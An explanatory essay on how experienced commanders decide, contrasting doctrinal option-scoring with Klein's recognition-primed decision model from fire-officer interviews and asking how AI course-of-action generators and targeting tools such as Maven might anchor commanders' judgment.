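# How Experienced Commanders Choose, and What a Machine's First Option Does to Their Judgment

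## How commanders are taught to decide, and where machines supply options

A commander, in an army or a fire service, decides what other people will do next in a situation that is dangerous and only partly known. There are two rival accounts of how commanders make this choice. In the textbook account, called selection, the commander compares several plans and picks the best. In the other, called recognition, the commander sees what kind of situation this is, and that brings an action to mind. Armies teach selection, but researchers in naturalistic decision making, the study of how experienced people decide in real work under time pressure, uncertainty and high stakes, have mostly reported recognition since a 1985 study of fire officers. The difference used to matter chiefly to psychologists and military instructors. It matters more widely now that software can draft a military plan in seconds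 and show it to a commander.

Here, an option is any action the commander could take at a given moment, whether or not the commander thinks of it. A course of action is a plan the commander could adopt that states who does what, where, when and why.

### Choosing from a set

Selection follows a simple procedure of listing the options, choosing the criteria, scoring every option on every criterion, and taking the one with the best total.

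Suppose a battalion has to seize a bridge. Its staff has drafted three courses of action: attack straight up the road (A), go round through the woods (B), or cross the river in boats at night (C). The staff ranks the plans on losses, speed and simplicity, with 1 for the best, so the plan with the lowest total wins. The commander worries most about losses, so the staff counts that ranking twice.

| Criterion | A: road | B: woods | C: river |
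|---|---|---|---|
| Losses (rank × 2) | 3 × 2 = 6 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Speed | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Simplicity | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 8 | 6 | 10 |

The woods win, but without the double weight on losses, the woods and the road tie at 5. If speed is given double weight instead, the road wins, 6 to 7. The result changes even though nobody has learned anything new about the bridge or the enemy. Army Chemical Review, a US Army professional journal, makes the same point with two plans and two criteria. Each plan ranks first on one criterion and second on the other, so their unweighted totals are equal and the weights decide which one is recommended. A staff that gives the heavier weight to the less important criterion will recommend the plan that does worse on the more important one.

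Ranks also discard information, since a gap between first and second place on losses could mean one casualty or two hundred. But the method puts the reasoning on paper, where a superior can question it, and lets a staff of specialists divide the work. It will also matter later that reordering the columns, for example by putting the river plan first, doesn't change the totals.

The US Army makes choosing between plans part of staff work through its Military Decision-Making Process. Army Study Guide's *Military Decision Making Process MDMP* lists seven steps, starting with receiving the mission. In the second, mission analysis, the staff works out what the higher headquarters wants, including tasks that the order implies but doesn't state. The staff then develops several courses of action and wargames them, playing each plan through against what the enemy will probably do. Only then does it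 compare the plans, often in a table like the one above. The commander approves one and the staff turns it into orders. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process*, a handbook for junior leaders, has separate chapters on developing, analysing and comparing courses of action, which suggests that much of an officer's training goes into these middle steps.

According to the Army Study Guide, the commander's early guidance can specify which courses of action the staff should work on, and in what priority. A commander who already has a plan in mind can therefore introduce it before anyone has drafted an alternative. Doctrine even permits a commander who is short of time to direct a single course of action.

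Brender (2025), a retired major who has taught the process, writes in *Risk-Decision Methodology* that planners struggle with the selection step. He thinks this is because the step feels redundant to staffs used to producing one directed course of action "with two throwaways". Plan C in the table is a throwaway, since Plan B beats it on every row and no choice of weights could make it win. A staff that fills in such a table does so as a formality, because the choice has already been made. Brender's remark is one instructor's impression and doesn't show how common the habit is. He presents it as a fault to correct, and it may be one, but it may also be a sign that the commander's idea came from something the table doesn't include.

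### An action that comes with the situation

Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist, argued in the 1950s that people cannot reliably pick the best option, because they do not know all their options and lack the time and mental capacity to rank the ones they do know. Instead they "satisfice", which means they decide what counts as good enough, consider options as they turn up, and take the first one that qualifies. A house seller who satisfices, for example, settles on a price and accepts the first offer that meets it, without waiting to see whether another buyer would pay more.

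A satisficer's choice can depend entirely on the order in which options come up. If plans A and B are both good enough, the commander adopts whichever came up first. Satisficing is only a rule for when to stop searching, so it doesn't explain why one option comes up before another.

The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz described an ability that might supply that first option. In *On War* (1832) he called it *coup d'oeil*, French for a glance. It lets a commander grasp at once a truth about the situation that other people would miss, or would reach only after long study. The phrase originally referred to judging terrain by eye, and Clausewitz extended it to the mind's eye. He counted the ability among the marks of military genius but said much less about how it works.

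Together, the two ideas roughly describe recognition. The commander sees a familiar kind of situation, thinks of an action, and takes it if it seems good enough, without comparing options in a table. The decision therefore depends on the quality of the first action that comes to mind, which depends on the commander's experience.

### How a machine drafts a plan

A course-of-action generator is a decision aid, a computer system that informs, proposes or checks a decision that a person makes. It takes a description of the forces, the ground and the enemy, and proposes one or more courses of action, usually with an estimate of how each would turn out. The content varies with the service. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), an official US Air Force account, gives re-basing aircraft and long-range strikes as examples, with tools that take account of risk, fuel, time, routes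 and the mix of forces. A bomber may have several routes to a target, each with its own dangers and its own need for refuelling, surveillance and suppression of air defences, and the software works out the combinations.

Armed forces publish little about how such systems work internally, but the Swedish Defence Research Agency is an exception. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen et al., 2025) describes a research prototype for a mechanised battalion in enough detail to follow it from input to output.

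The scenario is a defence of Rådmansö, in mid-Sweden near the town of Norrtälje. Sixteen enemy platoons, thirteen of armoured infantry and three of tanks, advance west along several roads. The user supplies the number and type of the defending platoons, the enemy's routes and timings, and a map with 14 marked areas, or "boxes", where fighting could happen. The machine must work out which platoon should go to which box.

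If every platoon counts as distinct, 16 platoons can be placed in 14 to the power of 16 ways, about two billion billion, which is too many for any computer to try. The program instead starts with a pool of 256 placements spread evenly across the possibilities and makes new ones from them. Sometimes it picks a placement, favoring better ones, and moves a single platoon, more often to a near box than a far one. Otherwise, it usually combines two placements, taking each platoon's position at random from one or the other. It tests every new placement in a simulated battle, adds it to the pool and drops the worst placement there. The search ends after 17 rounds in a row have brought nothing new into the best 40. For ten platoons, the program tests about 4,500 placements, which took an average of 7.6 minutes on twelve processor cores.

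The simulated battle is crude. Defending platoons drive to their boxes at 30 km/h. When the two sides meet, loss tables from the US Army's school at Fort Leavenworth determine the result, and neither terrain nor weather affects the fighting. Enemy platoons follow their recorded routes whatever the defenders do, until they break through or lose, so the "best" placement is the best only against an enemy who never changes route.

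Each battle ends in a score:

$$X = R_{end} + 0.2\,(B_{start} - B_{end}) - 0.1\,(R_{start} - R_{end})$$

Here $R$ is the enemy's combat value, a number for fighting strength, and $B$ is the defenders'. A lower score is better. The first term is the enemy strength that breaks through, the middle term is the defenders' losses, and the last gives credit for enemy losses. Like the scoring table, the formula has three criteria and fixed weights, but it is applied to thousands of columns instead of three. Schubert and colleagues set the weights in advance. A commander who would accept heavier losses to destroy more of the enemy would choose different weights, and might well get a different first-ranked plan.

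Schubert and colleagues decided against showing only the best placement on the screen, because the commander could then only accept or reject it, with little use for expertise. At worst, they thought, the commander would ignore the system altogether. But the top placements in a list of thousands tend to be nearly identical, so the program groups similar placements and displays the ten best groups as numbered circles, with the single best placement in circle 1. A circle's size shows how many placements are in the group, and its colour shows how well the best of them did. A text box shows where the platoons go on average. With seven defending platoons, the fewest that could stop the attack, only two of 51 groups contained a winning placement. The top-ranked one puts a single infantry platoon forward in box 8 to delay the enemy and five in box 12 for the decisive fight.

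Ten ranked circles give the commander more choice than one, but the task is still to select from a set that is already ranked. The inputs include no place for the commander's own plan. Schubert and colleagues list the interaction between system and decision maker among the questions they leave open, and their reported results come from computer runs on the scenario.

Other designs narrow the display further. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026), two of whom work for South Korea's defence ministry and its defence research agency, propose automating the whole planning sequence. A language model reads the order from higher headquarters and extracts the stated and implied tasks. Other software maps the terrain, estimates where unseen enemy units are likely to be, generates the feasible courses of action and wargames them. The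 system then recommends one based on its chance of success, expected damage and reliability, and must explain to the commander why it ranked that plan first. Software now carries out every step of the staff process, so a commander who joins at the last step gets a finished plan with its justification.

### What armed forces use in 2026

The system with the most users is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. Pentagon officials told a conference in September 2026 that its users had grown from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The growth coincided with the war against Iran. The officials credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of that war. NATO declared its own version fully operational in August 2026 (*Strategy and AI, Part I*, Military Strategy Magazine, 2026).

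The public accounts of Maven mostly describe something other than a course-of-action generator. Harper describes software that fuses data streams and intelligence for commanders and speeds up targeting. At US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, specialists built a tool on top of Maven that summarizes the last 24 hours for the commander each morning. *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the tool takes about 15 seconds to do work that used to occupy four or five people for hours. The summary affects what the commander notices, but he still decides what to do next.

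Targeting systems come closer to proposing options. Steven Feldstein, a former US official quoted in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), said that armed forces use such systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. Park and colleagues add that Anthropic's language model Claude, built into Maven, helps prioritise potential targets. Each nominated target is an option to strike, and the order of the list determines which option the officer sees first. The list is still far from a plan that sets out who does what, where, when and why. Feldstein complains that these systems do not address whether more and faster strikes lead to victory.

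Evidence that full generators are in service is weaker. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* places a planning project called Thunderforge at the US military's Pacific and European commands, but this is the company's own advertisement and poor evidence of how staffs use the tool. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, June 2026) covers a newer system, but the headline gives that speed only as an aim. Park and colleagues point out that military secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge how mature any of this technology is. The safest reading is that machine-made targets and summaries are in daily use on a very large scale, while machine-made courses of action are in trials and early deployment.

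The faster a machine works, the more likely its options are to arrive before the commander has an idea of their own. The Swedish program takes minutes, long enough for an experienced officer to look at the map and have an idea. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that in a 2025 US Air Force trial, AI tools produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, though not all were workable. Few people can form a view of a battle that quickly. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in a later trial in the same series, told Henley that the AI had not replaced the operators but had given them "a solid starting point to build from".

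Commanders who choose by comparing options can welcome good ones from any source. *Operational Art In The Digital Age* (Hochfellner, 2026) grants that AI can increasingly emulate parts of operational planning, but warns commanders against relying on it uncritically. To judge a plan critically, a commander needs something to compare it with. In the recognition account, this is the commander's starting point, the action that experience brings to mind when a situation looks familiar. What happens to that starting point when the machine shows its option before the commander has thought of one?

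## The case that experts recognise and rarely compare

The recognition account grew out of interviews with 26 fire officers in 1985. The US Army paid for the interviews because it wanted to build decision aids. Its Research Institute for the Behavioral and Social Sciences was trying to automate parts of staff work, and designing an aid for commanders requires some idea of how good commanders decide. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) gave an account of this that differed from the one in the Army's manuals.

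Gary Klein, a psychologist who ran a small research firm in Ohio, used firefighters as a stand-in for soldiers. He recalls on a USDA Forest Service web page that the institute wanted data on decisions in real, stressful situations, and that city fire officers seemed to him to have become expert at making them. He says earlier researchers had simply given college students a clear goal and a set of options and asked what they would do. That is a little unfair to his predecessors, since Klein himself mentions earlier work on such questions in medicine and business in *Naturalistic Decision Making* (2008).

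The three researchers expected to find comparison, only less of it than the textbooks prescribe. They defined a decision as choosing one option from two or more. They guessed that an officer with only seconds to decide would think of just two options and weigh them against each other, as in a two-column version of the scoring table from the bridge example. They thought this guess was radical at the time but later judged it too conservative.

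*A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025), from Klein's own training firm, ShadowBox Training, describes his first interview. A fire chief told Klein that the interview would be short because he didn't make decisions and just followed protocol. When Klein asked to see the protocol, the chief admitted that nobody had written it down.

### Finding decisions that nobody remembers making

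Seven of the ten fire departments that Klein and colleagues approached agreed to take part. The officers (sixteen chiefs, four captains and six lieutenants) averaged 23 years in firefighting, and none had fewer than 12. They described 32 incidents that had been out of the ordinary or hard to command, including 29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak. One enormous fire is counted three times, and another is counted twice because two officers each described it. Most of the incidents had happened within the previous year, though eleven were more than three years old.

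Each interview took about two hours. The officer first told the story from beginning to end. The interviewer then put the events on a timeline and went back through them, asking what the officer had seen and wanted at each point, which other options had come up, why the officer had chosen that course of action, and what someone with less experience might have done. Klein and colleagues pressed first for signs of calculation or comparison, and looked for another explanation only when they found none. If their questions biased the officers' answers, the bias was therefore towards the textbook account.

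The researchers then divided each incident into decision points, which were moments when more than one action was possible, whether or not the officer noticed. The officers mostly hadn't noticed the alternatives, so the interviewers had to ask which options a novice might foolishly consider, and sometimes had to suggest options themselves.

At one house fire, the captain made a choice that had reasons on both sides, but he did not experience it as a choice. He sent a crew with a hose into the building to attack the fire at its source. That sounds routine, but the crew could also have gone round the back, broken some windows and sprayed the fire from there, perhaps more quickly. The captain had never considered it. Water from the back would have driven the fire further into the house, and he wanted to drive it out. He added that people who should know better often do go round the back, to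 spare their crews the risk, and that this might be right if the house was empty or not worth saving.

This way of identifying decision points does make recognition easier to find. When the interviewer had to supply the alternative, the officer can't have compared it with anything, so every such point counts as evidence against comparison. Leaving these points out would be stricter, but it would miss most of what experienced officers do differently from novices.

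Each incident took three to seven hours to code. Members of the team read and criticised one another's coding, but Klein and colleagues didn't measure whether two coders working separately would reach the same answers.

### The counts

There were six ways to classify a decision point, including as a prototype match or an analogue match. In a prototype match, the officer recognised the situation as a familiar kind and knew what to do. A prototype is a general pattern built from many similar experiences. Officers who had been to hundreds of house fires no longer remembered most of them separately, but knew what a house fire was like. In an analogue match, the officer thought of one particular past event. One officer saw a billboard near the roof of a burning apartment building, remembered another billboard that had fallen, and had the crowd moved back.

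"Deliberated" meant that the officer had consciously weighed two or more options (comparative evaluation). "Constructed" meant that the situation was unfamiliar and the officer had to invent something. A procedural rule would have been an instruction that even a novice could safely follow. The last category, option selection, was for officers who chose from options someone else gave them.

| How the officer chose | Pumping station fire | All other incidents | Total |
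|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype match | 10 | 114 | 124 |
| Analogue match | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Deliberated | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Constructed | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Procedural rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Option selection | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 134 | 156 |

In their text, Klein and colleagues combine the three analogues with the prototypes, for a total of 127 matches, or 81% of the 156 decision points. Deliberation accounts for under 12% of the points.

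The count of zero for procedural rules depends partly on how a rule is defined. "If the roof is about to collapse, get out" is a sound rule but useless to anyone who can't tell that a roof is about to collapse. Klein and colleagues found no rule in the interviews that worked without that kind of knowledge, and they admit that a rule that takes account of circumstances is hard to distinguish from a prototype.

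The zero for option selection matters more here because that category fits a commander looking at ten numbered circles on a screen. The coders found no such cases, so the interviews contain no evidence on how experienced officers treat options that someone else has supplied. Klein and colleagues could only predict how they would.

The numbers in the paper's text don't quite match its tables. Officers compared options at 16 points according to the text, but 18 according to the table. The text gives 28 points at which the officer identified more than one option, while the deliberated and constructed points in the table add up to 29. Neither difference changes the main result, since comparison stays between 10% and 12%.

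But comparison may have been rare in these interviews mainly because officers seldom had more than one option in mind. At about 128 of the 156 decision points, they had only one, so there was nothing to compare. At the other 28 or so, they compared their options more often than not. A machine that shows a commander several options provides alternatives to compare from the start.

Officers estimated that 122 of the 156 decisions (78%) took less than a minute. Outside the pumping station fire, 108 of the 117 matches took less than a minute, compared with five of the ten deliberated decisions. These are rough estimates from memory, and an answer like "immediately" was counted as less than a minute. They also leave out the time officers spent working out what was going on, which Klein and colleagues concede was often the most important part of the decision.

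Even the officers who did compare options used nothing like the scoring table. One had lost the chance to contain a fire and had to choose which neighbouring buildings to save. He picked the newer ones, on the side that seemed most at risk. Another needed to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned, and chose a hand ladder rather than the remains of the staircase because it was safer. A third was worried that a gas leak would start fires in nearby houses, and had to decide whether to break into an empty one or look for a key. He didn't break in, because he knew the public thought of firefighters as "ax-wielding morons". Each officer chose among the options already there on the basis of a single consideration, such as safety or time, and none looked for more options.

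How rare comparison appears also depends on which decisions researchers count. Klein, Orasanu and colleagues (1993) note in *Decision Making in Action* that the 1985 figure included every decision point in an incident, even trivial ones. When Klein's team later looked only at fire officers' non-routine command decisions, recognition accounted for 58% of 48 decision points among experienced commanders and 46% of 33 among novices. With so few decision points, the gap between the two groups could easily be chance. In a study of forest fires, recognition accounted for 51% of 110 decision points. The share was 56% for decisions about fighting the fire and 39% for decisions about the organisation, such as whether to relieve someone of command.

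These later studies coded a decision as analytical if the person showed any sign of comparing two options, even briefly, so they probably overstate comparison somewhat. A 1987 check of the coding methods found that coders agreed on between 87% and 94% of cases, which partly addresses the worry about the first study. On this evidence, experienced commanders rely on recognition more often than they compare options. The claim that they hardly ever compare options holds for the ordinary decisions in an incident, but much less well for the hard ones.

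### A fire that nobody recognised

One incident in the 1985 study looks different from the rest. On Christmas Eve, at a station that pumped oil and gas to the Midwest, a storage tank ruptured and the oil caught fire. The flames stood more than 50 feet high, the wind chill was 40 below zero Fahrenheit, and the site had no water and very little foam. Fire companies came from six small towns. Their officers wore masks against the cold, so people couldn't see who was in charge.

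None of the chiefs had ever handled a fire like this, and one commander said afterwards, "Our heads were like stone." They did what the textbook recommends, holding meetings, listing their resources and arguing over the options. One full tank was burning around its rim. Crews could climb it with a hose, which had worked at smaller rim fires years before, or spray foam from a ladder truck parked on the highway. The chiefs discussed the danger to the crew if the tank burst, and the chance of losing a $400,000 truck on the rough ground closer in. They chose the highway. The wind broke up the foam before it could cover the fire, and the chiefs pulled everyone back when the flames at another tank surged.

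Two specialists from a southern company finally arrived at four in the morning, and the chiefs could see that they knew at once what to do and where to get the equipment. Klein and colleagues treat the contrast as support for recognition, because the fire that had reduced the chiefs to the level of novices was familiar to people who had seen others like it. The specialists' confidence can't have been the deciding factor, because an earlier team of experts from an oil company had boasted of its courage, but its truck froze and its pump failed.

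How much the chiefs deliberated is uncertain. Klein and colleagues write that about 59% of the pumping station decisions came from deliberation, which would be 13 of the 22, but their table has eight, or 36%. Adding the four constructed decisions brings the total to only 12. ShadowBox Training says most of the exceptions to recognition came from this one fire, but in the tables it accounts for 12 of the 29, and ordinary incidents account for the other 17. Without the pumping station, matches make up 117 of 134 decision points, or 87%.

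The chiefs may have deliberated because they lacked experience, because they had more time, or because they were deciding as a group and had to talk. The researchers rated the time pressure as low or moderate at 19 of the 22 points. In other incidents, the officer was about to lose control of the fire or somebody's life was in danger at more than two thirds of the points. But time may not fully explain why the chiefs deliberated. Klein and colleagues later reported (1993) that experienced design engineers under no time pressure still relied on recognition for 60% of 51 difficult decisions.

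### How recognition produces an action

The researchers used the interviews to build a detailed model of recognition, which they called the recognition-primed decision. The word "primed" is meant to leave room for a check, because recognising the situation suggests the action but doesn't decide it.

A captain answered a call about a basement fire in a four-storey apartment building. He saw no smoke at the front, went round the side and down to the basement, and found flames in the laundry chute. He knew this kind of fire. It had started low and was climbing a vertical shaft, and it was probably still small.

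Recognising the fire gave him four things at once. He knew which cues mattered, above all how far up the chute the fire had got. He had a realistic goal, which was to put the fire out before it spread. He had expectancies, or ideas of what should happen next if he had read the situation correctly, in this case that his crews would reach a floor above the fire before the fire did. He also had a typical action, which was to send hoses to the floors above and attack the fire from there. Together, these made up most of his situation awareness, his understanding of what was happening, why, and what was likely to follow.

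The crews reported that the fire had already passed them. Back at the front of the building, the captain saw signs that it had reached the top floor and was spreading along the corridor. This was now a different kind of fire, and all four things changed. His goal became getting people out. The front staircase, which had not mattered to him a few minutes earlier, was now the main escape route. He expected the fire to move fast enough to threaten the evacuation. He called a second alarm and sent his crews to search the building. He never weighed fighting the fire against evacuating, because he knew what to do once he recognised the new situation.

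A prototype can hold several actions in order, with the most typical first. Klein and colleagues call this an action queue. If there is no time to think, the officer carries out the first action. If there is time, the officer tries it in a mental simulation, imagining it step by step to see whether it would work. The officer carries out the action if it works in the simulation, or modifies it first if it has a flaw that can be fixed. If the flaw can't be fixed, the officer drops the action and simulates the next one in the queue.

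At a car crash, for instance, an acting lieutenant found an unconscious driver behind doors that wouldn't open. Standard procedure was to prise the metal apart with a hydraulic tool, and other firefighters were shouting for it. But the lieutenant noticed that the roof posts were almost severed, and thought of lifting the driver out through the top, which he had heard of but never done. He imagined the whole sequence twice, including the angle of the lift and how to support the driver's back. It seemed to work both times, so he gave the order. The rescue succeeded, but he hadn't foreseen that the driver's legs would be stuck under the dashboard, and other firefighters had to free his knees.

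Simon's satisficer examines one option at a time and stops at the first that is good enough, a process called serial evaluation. Klein adds that experienced people can produce a plausible option as the first one they consider, because experience has already sorted the options. *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, the summary on his website, treats this as the model's most critical claim. Klein and colleagues compare this ability to Clausewitz's *coup d'oeil*, but attribute it to experience of many earlier fires rather than to genius.

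Psychologists already had a similar rule, called conjunctive standards, in which a person checks one option against a minimum on each criterion and moves to the next if it fails any of them. Klein and colleagues considered it the closest fit among the existing theories but still rejected it. It doesn't explain where a good first option comes from, and they never saw an officer go down a list of criteria. The officers imagined carrying out the action and looked for problems. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had described chess grandmasters doing much the same, settling early on a favourite move and then exploring it in depth.

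Serial evaluation has a practical advantage in an emergency because the officer always has an action ready, which is the one they are considering. A staff using a scoring table has no recommendation until it adds up the scores.

About ten years after the interviews, Klein divided the model into three variations, according to where the difficulty lies. In the first, a simple match, the officer recognises the situation, knows what to do and does it. Most matches in the 1985 study were of this kind. In the second, diagnosing the situation, the officer isn't sure what is going on and has to work that out before knowing what to do. In the third, evaluating the action, the officer understands the situation but doubts that the usual action will work, and so simulates it.

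Commanders can also use mental simulation for diagnosis, by imagining what could have led to the events they have seen. In a case from Klein and colleagues' 1993 book, an Israeli general had to decide what to do about a Libyan airliner in Israeli-held airspace. He was willing to believe that it was a commercial flight that had strayed off course. But the pilot seemed to prepare for landing and then fled west. The general tried to imagine why an innocent pilot would do that, and couldn't. He concluded that the flight wasn't legitimate and had fighters force it down. It was an ordinary passenger flight that had lost its way, and more than a hundred people died. Klein comments that it is hard to name a better way to have decided, even in hindsight. That seems generous, because the general treated his failure to think of an innocent explanation as evidence that there wasn't one.

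### Four options over a highway

The case Klein and colleagues work through most fully involves evaluating actions. One winter night in 1985, a lieutenant took his rescue squad to a woman who was threatening to jump from a highway overpass. When they arrived, she had already fallen and was lying face down, barely conscious, across the metal bars supporting a road sign above the interstate. Two of his crew climbed out without safety ropes and held on to her. The lieutenant sent a ladder truck down to block traffic and raise its ladder. He then had to find a way to fasten her to something.

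He first thought of the Kingsley harness, the standard equipment for such a rescue. It snaps on quickly, but from the front. He imagined his crew turning her over on the bars and saw that they could all fall. He thought fastening it from behind would severely strain her back, so he rejected the harness. Tests the next day showed that he was right about the strain.

He next considered the Howd strap, another standard piece of equipment, which loops around the victim. It also attaches from the front, so he rejected it for the same reason. He tried to think of another way to use the strap, but found none simple enough to talk his crew through.

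Then he remembered the ladder belt. Firefighters wear it around the waist and clip it to a ladder so that they don't fall off. It goes on easily from behind, it has a single buckle, and his crew could tie it to a rope. When he imagined using it, it worked, and he called for one within a minute of reaching the overpass.

He had considered four options one at a time, asking whether each would work on this woman in this position, and had never asked whether the strap was better than the harness. The first two came to him in the order his training would suggest, and after those he began to improvise.

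Once the woman was fastened into the ladder belt, the lieutenant tried to have his crew rig a Howd strap around her upper body so that they could lift her, but they couldn't follow his directions, and she started to slide. The ladder crew was now in position below, so he decided to lower her to them, using the belt to guide her. But ladder belts are made for sturdy firefighters in thick coats, and even at its tightest this one was too big for a slender woman in a light jacket. She slipped through it and fell, fortunately into the arms of the crew on the ladder.

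The lieutenant realised only afterwards that tying a rope around her wrists would have been a simple answer. Fire services no longer thought of rope as a main rescue tool, and it had never come to mind.

Two things went wrong here. He had imagined how the belt would go on, but apparently not whether it would hold someone her size, and a more careful check might have caught that. The rope was also not among the four options he thought of. Examining those four more carefully would not have produced it, and neither would scoring them in a table, since none of them worked. Only a prompt from outside, or a different stock of experience, could have brought the rope to mind.

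### When the fire doesn't behave

Besides guiding preparation, expectancies help a commander notice when they have misread the situation, because events will sooner or later fail to match what they expected. Klein and colleagues found three decision points at which the officer acted because something didn't fit.

In the best known of these, a captain led a hose crew into a house, found what looked like the source of the fire towards the back, and sprayed it. The water had little effect, so he backed off and tried again. The house was getting very hot, and it was strangely quiet. He had no idea what was happening, but he ordered everyone out. Soon afterwards the floor gave way above the main fire, which had been in the basement the whole time.

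The captain had taken this for an ordinary room fire. Water on an ordinary room fire cools the room, and a fire large enough to make a room that hot is also loud. Here the water was hitting only the tip of a much larger fire under the floor, and the floor was muffling the noise. The room therefore stayed hot despite the water and was too quiet for its heat. The captain put his order down to a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues infer that he had reacted to this mismatch without being able to name it.

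The longer account in their appendix is less tidy. The fire had happened ten years before the interview. The captain was in charge of the ground floor, not the whole incident. He had just sent one of his men outside for a rest and taken over the nozzle himself. When he ordered the others out, they thought the man he had sent outside was missing, and the captain stayed behind and went to a window to ask about him. At that moment the floor of the next room collapsed, and he escaped by jumping out.

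In this version the captain can also say more about what had bothered him. He explained that the fire should have cooled when they put water on it, and it didn't. "The quietness got me," he said. He usually left the ear flaps of his mask open, so he could feel the heat and hear how little noise there was. The same signs were present for everyone in the room, but only someone who expected the water to work, and was close enough to notice that it hadn't, could have recognised them as a warning.

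## The case that recognition needs checking

The officers in the 1985 fire study described what they remembered doing. Even if they remembered accurately, they may not have known how they decided, and they may not have decided well. Both possibilities affect what to tell a commander, because the first action that comes to mind deserves trust only if it is usually a good one.

### What an interview can establish

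People can be confident and wrong about the reasons for their own choices. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued this in 1977, partly from an experiment with nylon stockings. They laid out four identical pairs and asked shoppers to pick the best. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. None mentioned the pair's position, and nearly all denied that position had influenced them. A fire officer who says he just knew what to do may understand his choice no better than the shoppers understood theirs.

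Klein and colleagues had an answer to this objection. They asked officers what they had been seeing, hearing and thinking at a particular moment, rather than simply asking why they had done something, which invites guesswork. Herbert Simon and Anders Ericsson had defended reports of that kind. The officers were also willing to contradict their interviewers. When an interviewer suggested an option an officer might have considered, the officer insisted that he hadn't.

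This is a good reply to the suspicion that the officers wanted to please, but it doesn't deal with forgetting. An officer who considered an option for two seconds at a fire three years ago and then dropped it may not remember it. The researchers rode along on some fire calls, but serious fires were so rare that they decided sending observers wasn't worthwhile. So they had little to check the officers' memories against.

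Counting the points where interviewers had to supply the alternative may inflate the share of recognition, but recognition would probably still be more common than deliberation without them. If about half of the 127 matches were decisions only in the researchers' view, dropping those 64 would raise the share of deliberated decisions from 12% to about 20%. The researchers would have to drop 109 of the 127 before deliberation was as common as recognition.

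How many options a researcher counts also depends on what they call an option. *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* describes four uses of the word. In one study of police officers facing a possible threat, the thought "I think the suspect has a gun" counted as an option because it was relevant to the officer's goal. The fire captains had dozens of options by that standard, but usually only one by the standard of Klein and colleagues.

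The first study had no formal reliability check. The team's 1987 check of its coding makes this less of a problem, but even perfect agreement between coders would not show that an officer had remembered the events correctly.

The most serious gap is that nobody scored whether the decisions were right. Klein and colleagues studied how experienced officers decide, and chose them by rank and years of service. They did notice mistakes. At a fire in the lower basement of a restaurant, a commander went down to look before ordering any hoses, because he thought he would be quicker without a crew. He found the fire, then had to climb several flights of stairs to fetch the crew and lead them back. Another commander got caught up in a rescue and went into the burning building, which left nobody outside to place the equipment properly. The researchers also thought that fire officers tend to keep fighting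 a fire after they should have given up the building.

Klein and colleagues questioned the value of teaching people to generate and evaluate several options if they will have to decide under time pressure. That advice depends on how well people decide, even though a study that only describes how they decide needn't measure it. Their evidence on quality came from two earlier laboratory studies by other researchers. People trained in analytic strategies did better when they had enough time, but there was no sign that the strategies helped when time was short. These results support the advice for a lieutenant on an overpass, but they favor the textbook method of comparing options for a staff with an afternoon to plan.

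"We do not present our data as firm evidence supporting our model," Klein and colleagues wrote, though they said the interviews had let them generate new hypotheses. Edgar Johnson, the technical director of the Army institute that paid for the work, went further in his foreword, writing that the researchers had tested a pattern-recognition model on firefighters and that "the basic paradigm was validated". But the researchers had built the recognition model to fit what the officers told them, so the same interviews couldn't also test it. A real test would check a new prediction, such as that the first option an expert thinks of will be better than the later ones.

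### Confident and wrong

In the 1950s Daniel Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. After watching them in field tests and interviewing them, he felt that he knew each of them and could tell how they would do in combat. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but his feeling of knowing the candidates remained as strong as ever. He called this the illusion of validity. He and Amos Tversky later founded the study of heuristics and biases, the mental shortcuts people use and the systematic errors that result.

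The story appears in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), which Kahneman wrote with Gary Klein, whose own formative experience was with fire officers who got things right. The two set out to map their disagreements and were surprised to find few. They report that their sharpest differences were emotional. Kahneman enjoys seeing overconfident experts embarrassed, and Klein enjoys hearing about formal procedures that fail.

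The sceptical evidence begins with studies in which simple formulas outperformed professionals. In one study, 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The researcher worked out how much weight each clinician seemed to give to each of the test's 11 scales, and used those weights to judge new cases. The formula built from a clinician's judgments was almost always more accurate than the clinician. It used no information that the clinician lacked, but it applied the same weights every time, while people judge the same case differently on different days. In a review of 136 comparisons, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, formulas beat human judges in 63, tied in 65 and lost in 8.

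Other experiments use questions that quickly bring a wrong answer to mind. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents. Checking takes a few seconds, yet about half of students at the most selective American universities give the wrong answer, as do up to 90% of students elsewhere.

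Anchoring is more troubling for recognition because it affects what memory supplies. Suppose one group is asked whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, and another whether it costs more or less than $30,000. Both groups then estimate the average. Kahneman and Klein would expect their estimates to differ by as much as $35,000, half the gap between the two figures. The high figure makes people think of Mercedes and BMWs, and the low one makes them think of Volkswagens. Even if they then average carefully, they are averaging an unrepresentative set of cars. People influenced in this way confidently deny it, much like the shoppers with the stockings.

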